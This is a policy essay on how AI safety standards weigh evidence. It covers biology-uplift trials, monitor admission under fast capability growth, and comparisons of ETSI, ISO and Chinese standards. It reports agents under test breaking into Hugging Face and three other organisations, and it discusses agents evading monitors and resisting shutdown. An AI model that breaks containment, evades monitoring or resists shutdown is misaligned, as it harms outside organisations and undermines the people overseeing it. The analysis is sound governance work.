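A cryptographic attack from 2022 still works on the same algorithm today. Evidence about AI models loses value faster, because developers replace the models and people learn to use them better.

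*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous questions, so the results bear directly on how useful an output filter for biology would be.

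In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with language models did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

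A committee that concluded from the trial by Hong and colleagues that a biology filter isn't urgent would be relying on results from older models. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the results were published on 18 February 2026. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models before the results were published. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

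The trial was also imprecise when it was new. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, where access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Those tasks require no hands-on laboratory skill, which may explain much of the difference.

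Some of the trial's findings should still hold after its percentages are out of date. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single language model, which suggests that beginners need to see how to handle cells as well as read about it. A better chatbot won't immediately remove that obstacle. The method will also remain useful, and a second team could repeat the trial with current models in much less time than the first team took to design it.

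Evidence about safeguards can also become outdated. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a newer model's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A committee that had admitted a monitor based on tests with the earlier model would need new tests.

Other measures stay effective for much longer. If an agent's software cuts its power ten seconds after the last valid message, the timer will still run on time when the agent is more capable, though a more capable agent may find a way around it. Encryption of a model's weights doesn't get weaker when the model gets better at chemistry. A committee could therefore set a longer review period for a measure that doesn't depend on what the model can do.

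### Three years of drafting

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses a stricter measure of success and gives a doubling time of just over four months.

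An ISO project may take 36 months to reach the approval stage. If the length of tasks that AI agents can do kept doubling every four months, it would double nine times in that period. Suppose researchers test a monitor at the start of the project, on agents that can do one-hour tasks. By the approval stage, agents would be able to do 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, which METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would be able to do tasks of about 35 hours.

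These figures are rough. The tasks are mostly in software, the trend could slow, and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. Longer tasks also don't necessarily make a monitor fail. But a committee would need a strong reason to assume that a test from the start of the project still applied at the end.

Complete evidence may expire before a committee gets it. Supporters of early admission could cite this to argue for a lower evidence bar, but in the worked example it weakens the case for waiting without justifying early admission. Suppose a working monitor lasts just one year before new agents learn to avoid it. Waiting for the one-year test then yields nothing, because the monitor expires as the test ends. But a committee that trusted the old result and admitted the monitor would lose 5 units on average.

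Provisional admission still yields 2.5 in the first year. After that the monitor is useless whatever the test showed, so with probability q developers spend 10 units over the next two years without any benefit. The average is 2.5 − 10q, and waiting becomes better once q is above 0.25 instead of 0.5. Rapid progress therefore increases both the value of admitting a measure early and the importance of removing it on time.

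### Shorter reviews or a lower bar?

Someone who wants a high bar for evidence can reply that rapid change justifies more frequent reviews but not weaker evidence. If a measure may stop working within a year, a first review after five years is too late, however good the original evidence was. Within days of the news reports, NIST advised against using Dual_EC, which shows that a standards body can act quickly.

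Reviewing measures more often would also have drawbacks. Few experts can judge a monitor, and a yearly vote would take up much of their time. Small companies and charities, which already struggle to attend, would find it harder to keep up. Frequent changes would annoy developers who had just redesigned a product to comply. A review without new tests achieves little, because members would mostly be voting on the same results.

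A committee could avoid some of this by dividing the work as Roberts and Ziosi recommend, so that a safety institute updates the tests while the formal requirement stays the same. The committee could also name events that trigger an early review, such as a published attack on the monitor or a new model that does much better than those in the original tests. SIKE's designers and NIST responded to the attack on SIKE without waiting for a scheduled date.

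But shorter reviews don't help a committee decide whether to admit a measure in the first place. If a good test takes a year and developers release new models every few months, no monitor will ever have a complete test on current models, and a committee that insisted on one would never admit any monitor. It has to accept results from older models, together with a shorter check on a current one and a reason to think that the results carry over. This requires less evidence than the strictest supporters of testing want, but it still rules out a monitor that nobody has tested on any agent.

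A committee could reasonably admit a cheap monitor based on last year's results and check it again in six months. But even an early review could come too late for a change to an agent's rewards, so the committee should wait for tests on current agents before admitting one, even if that leaves the standard without such a measure for several years. In the meantime, it could restrict what those agents may control.

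## How admission rules affect which risks standards cover

Requiring strong evidence for each measure can leave a standard with detailed clauses on harmful answers and only a general clause that might cover agents resisting shutdown. This requirement could therefore affect which risks developers work on, as well as which safeguards they use.

### From tests to attention

This imbalance may reinforce itself. Once a standard requires a filter and limits how many harmful answers it can miss, developers who want a certificate put people and money into passing the test. Those people develop better tests for harmful answers, which gives the next committee more evidence about filters. No certificate depends on what an agent does when someone tries to switch it off, so fewer people study that, and the next committee again has too little evidence to write a specific clause.

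Suppose a developer has 20 testers, 12 working on harmful answers and 8 on shutdown, and each produces one usable test a year. If the developer moves 4 testers from shutdown to harmful answers to prepare for certification, the next committee will have 16 new tests for harmful answers and 4 for shutdown, instead of 12 and 8.

This assumes the developer has a fixed number of testers. If it hires four more people to get the certificate, work on shutdown continues as before. The cycle also stops if somebody funds the missing tests. Attention might be just as uneven without a standard, since Casper and colleagues complained that researchers in general study what is easy to measure.

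If the feedback is strong, we would expect published standards to be precise about risks that are easy to test and vague about the rest. We would also expect tests to usually exist before the requirements that use them.

### Security duties without pass marks

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a European standard on protecting AI systems from attack. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Developers must, for example, keep an audit trail, limit attacks through the interfaces they offer to customers and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. They must test every system before releasing it, and ETSI recommends independent testers.

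Developers must also design their systems to withstand attacks, but the standard doesn't specify which attacks or how often a system may fail. An assessor can easily check that a developer has a vulnerability policy, but it is much harder to judge whether a system withstands attacks well enough.

The history of the standard gives the feedback theory only weak support. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes ways to attack a neural network and to measure how thoroughly a test has exercised the network. The security requirements followed in April 2025 as a Technical Specification and became a European Standard that December, but the standard's references don't include the testing report. ETSI also planned a separate specification for assessing conformity, which, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber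 security*, it was still developing in January 2026.

ETSI put the duties in its standard before it had finished the method for checking them. It drew on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice, as techUK explains. The standard includes what ETSI calls "novel measures" alongside established good practice.

Bias is a different case, because tests for it exist but EN 304 223 has no requirement on it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* describes another ETSI report, which contains metrics for freedom from bias as well as for correctness and security. EN 304 223 probably leaves out bias because it is a security standard, but the omission still shows that having a test for a risk doesn't guarantee a requirement on it.

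### Processes that fit any risk

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares this and other international risk standards with the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The standards describe how an organisation should look for risks, while the frameworks mostly start from a list of risks the company has already chosen.

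Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how several risks might combine. A careful developer could apply this to the risk that an agent resists shutdown, even if no accepted test for it exists, but a careless developer could follow the same steps without ever considering shutdown. ISO/IEC 42001 is similarly flexible.

A high evidence bar for safeguards barely reduces this kind of coverage, because the process doesn't depend on any particular safeguard. But the process may not suit the newest systems well. In their 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues point out that both documents mainly address narrow AI, systems built for a limited task.

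### China's pass marks

China has made much more use of numbers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) has applied since 1 November 2025 to companies that offer generative AI to the public. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern prohibited content such as incitement to subvert the state, terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The others include breaches of privacy, copyright violations and inaccurate answers in sensitive uses.

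A provider must check a sample from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". An appendix describes how to assess the provider's data and model:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
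| Generated answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The provider draws the questions about generated answers from a bank of at least 2,000, which it must update every month. The limit on refusing harmless questions prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

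The 90 per cent pass mark covers all the risks together, so a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass. The bank needs only 20 questions on privacy. If it contains 2,000 in all, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model could breach someone's privacy in all ten answers and lose only one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would catch this, but it would need more than ten questions on each risk to be reliable.

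The standard is much less exact about attacks. Providers must monitor what users enter for malicious inputs and regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let someone control its behaviour. An assessor checks the documents and records to see whether they did this. The standard sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

Some of the contrasts fit the feedback theory well. Users must be able to stop the provider from training on what they type, and the standard suggests that the option be no more than four clicks from the main screen, which is easy to check by counting. But if a provider's model controls machinery, the protective measures need only be "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario".

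The 31 risks don't include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, does include this risk, but it is guidance and doesn't set pass marks like those in GB/T 45654. Ziosi and colleagues also mention a 2025 proposal on frontier risks by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Later Chinese standards may go further, so GB/T 45654 is a poor guide to the country's policy as a whole.

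The companies that must follow the standard may also face little pressure to do so. In the introduction to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

### Four standards compared

In the table below, "cyberattack" means an attack on the AI system. An "indirect duty" is one that could reduce the risk, although the clause containing it has another main purpose.

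| Risk | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 | GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Specific duties, no pass mark | General process duty | Recommended general process | Specific duties, checked through records |
| Bias | Nothing | General process duty | Recommended general process | Test with a pass mark |
| Prohibited content | Nothing | General process duty | Recommended general process | Test with a pass mark |
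| Loss of control | Indirect duties on permissions, separation and human oversight | General process duty | Recommended general process | Nothing specific |

The row for loss of control is what the feedback theory predicts, since few tests for it are widely accepted and no standard in the table requires one. The theory doesn't explain the row for cyberattack, because researchers have studied attacks on AI for years and have plenty of tests, yet neither EN 304 223 nor the Chinese standard sets a limit on successful attacks. The availability of tests therefore can't be the only thing that decides how precise a clause is.

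The amount of text about a risk is also an unreliable guide to how well people understand it. Ziosi and colleagues warn in their review that an area may have few listed problems because researchers haven't explored it enough to find them. The same caution applies to the table. EN 304 223 has dozens of provisions on security partly because people know many ways it can fail, and a single line about oversight may mean that nobody has looked closely.

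Ziosi and colleagues also distinguish problems that experts can't agree how to solve from problems with an agreed solution that companies don't carry out. Tests would help with the disagreements among experts. If a company ignores an accepted safeguard, an auditor or a regulator is needed, and changing how much evidence a standard requires would make little difference.

### Risks that companies can measure

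Frontier safety frameworks offer a clearer example of measurability affecting coverage. Ziosi and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The framework listed autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards, both relevant to loss of control, as topics for further research because they did not yet meet these criteria. Measurability was only one of the five criteria, so it may not have been the obstacle in each case.

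Meta used almost the same criteria in 2025 but left out measurability, and its framework still concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Two companies are a tiny sample, but dropping the measurability criterion evidently doesn't guarantee wider coverage.

In the frameworks, one test can also lead to another. Anthropic does an initial assessment of a model's abilities, then a fuller one where appropriate. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and investigates further if it finds them. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a risk that has no quick test can't trigger the fuller one.

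Companies in other industries sometimes have to meet limits that nobody could test directly. In aviation, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about 114,000 years of flying. Engineers estimate the risk from data on individual parts and how those parts fail together. Nobody can yet make such an estimate convincingly for an agent's motives, but a committee shouldn't assume that firm requirements are possible only for risks that can be tested directly.

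### When agents under test got out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the break-in (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). None of the affected organisations had agreed to be part of the tests.

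All four standards in the table already existed, although national bodies had until 30 September to publish EN 304 223. None was binding on OpenAI or Anthropic, and no harmonised standard under the AI Act yet had legal effect. None of the four appears to have required developers to test whether an agent could escape its test environment.

EN 304 223 came closest, with two clauses that would be useful for containment. Developers must create separate environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls that enforce the separation and limit access to what is necessary. An AI system that interacts with other systems may have only the permissions it needs to function. But ETSI explains the separation mainly as a way to keep training data in its intended environment, so it is less clear that it would protect outsiders from a developer's agent.

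The ETSI standard's monitoring clauses have a similar gap. They require operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommend analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour. The Chinese standard also requires separate environments for training and running a model, to prevent data leaks and improper access.

A clause requiring separation might not have prevented the incidents. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so both companies could perhaps have shown an auditor a containment policy. The useful requirement would have been an independent test of the barrier before each evaluation.

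Lack of evidence is a weak reason for leaving out that requirement. Engineers have isolated dangerous software for decades, and they routinely check whether a test environment can reach the internet. Testing whether the isolation holds against a capable AI agent is newer and harder, but a committee could at least have required the routine check. It's more likely that the people who wrote these security clauses thought of AI as something to protect from intruders and didn't expect it to break into other systems itself.

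### Law, money and seats on committees

Legal demands explain much of the table. The Chinese standard supports the registration of services that can influence public opinion, and the last item in its first group of risks is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. The authorities wanted control over such content, and the committee worked out how to test for it. Assessment methods take up more than half of the English translation. The demand for a requirement seems to have led to the tests, whereas the feedback theory predicts the reverse order.

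The same explanation applies in Europe, where EN 18286 exists because the AI Act requires a quality management system. The Commission didn't ask for a standard on general-purpose models, so CEN and CENELEC had no instruction to write one about agents that resist shutdown, whatever evidence researchers could offer.

Commercial interest could also explain some of the pattern in the table, but not all of it. EN 304 223 mostly protects assets that a developer would want to protect anyway, such as models and data. In China, about 40 organisations drafted GB/T 45654, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud. Several security companies, which could gain from more testing, also took part. But AI companies would probably not have chosen to check thousands of answers for prohibited content if the government had not wanted it.

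Which risks a standard covers probably also depends on who has the staff and time to take part. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described large companies with full-time specialists and charities with barely any time. The people whom a biased system would harm are more likely to depend on the charities.

Loss of control doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because all of them predict that standards will neglect it. It has no accepted test, few laws address it specifically, companies earn little by preventing harm to others, and few committee members are responsible for considering it. Bias is more informative because tests for it exist. The Chinese standard sets a pass mark for bias, as the government wanted, while the European security standard leaves bias out.

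Comparing the texts of standards can't show how much evidence requirements affect which risks the standards cover, and no published study appears to isolate that effect. To measure it, a researcher would need to know which clauses a committee rejected and why, or to compare two committees that had the same legal task but different rules on evidence.

### The Ombudsman's request

In Europe, outsiders can't easily get this information. ETUC says in its AI standards newsletter that confidentiality requirements cover all ongoing projects. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group objected that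 the standards bodies don't publish drafters' names or meeting minutes, and that the interests represented are unbalanced.

The European Ombudsman's inquiry also covers what happens when a finished standard reaches the Commission. She asked which criteria the Commission would use to review the substance of AI standards and whether it had the expertise to do so. She also asked whether it would replace a deficient standard with "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. The answers bear on how much evidence a measure needs, because the Commission is the last body that could check whether the measure works.

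On 27 November, Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, asked the European Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission replied in February 2026. In a letter of 30 April, she requested a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal powers to demand more transparency from the standards organisations, and how it would handle requests for documents (Anjinho, 2026).

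Published minutes could help show how admission rules affect which risks a standard covers. If a committee dropped a clause on shutdown, outsiders could see whether its members had lacked a test, objected to the cost or thought the law didn't call for the clause. A list of drafters would reveal less. The Chinese standard names more than 80 people, but readers still can't tell why it omits loss of control.

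Openness could also make some participants more cautious about what they disclose. An engineer may not want to describe a weakness in their employer's product if a competitor can read the minutes. Committees could publish their reasons for admitting or rejecting a measure but withhold details that would help an attacker.

### The appearance of coverage

A committee worried about gaps could add a clause such as "the developer shall take appropriate measures to prevent loss of control". Supporters of a high evidence bar reasonably object that this clause would fill an empty cell in the table and reassure customers without making any agent safer.

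The publicity for EN 304 223 suggests that this can happen. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* quotes Scott Cadzow, chair of the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, as saying it means organisations "can have full confidence in AI systems" that are secure by design. Buyers are more likely to hear this claim than to read the standard's own warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers apply controls.

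Weak clauses can also make it easy for developers to comply. Holtman argued that a standard may leave an unsafe system with no way to conform, but a clause that requires only "appropriate measures" always leaves such a system a way to conform.

A pass mark can mislead customers in the same way. A Chinese model that failed every question on privacy could still score 90 per cent overall, and a customer who saw only the result would think the model had passed on privacy. The objection that vague clauses give false reassurance therefore also applies to some well-tested clauses, and it isn't a reason to leave a poorly understood risk out of a standard altogether.

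A more useful clause on loss of control would require evidence without claiming protection. It could read, "The developer shall test whether the agent interferes with its own shutdown, and shall publish the number of attempts, the conditions and the results." An assessor could check whether the developer had done this, and the next committee would have more tests to work with, which would weaken the feedback. The certificate could list the risks for which the system had passed a test separately from those for which the developer had only reported results.

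Developers might choose easy tests, or stop testing once they had enough results to publish. Outside testers would have to choose at least some of the test conditions, and small developers would need help paying these testers.
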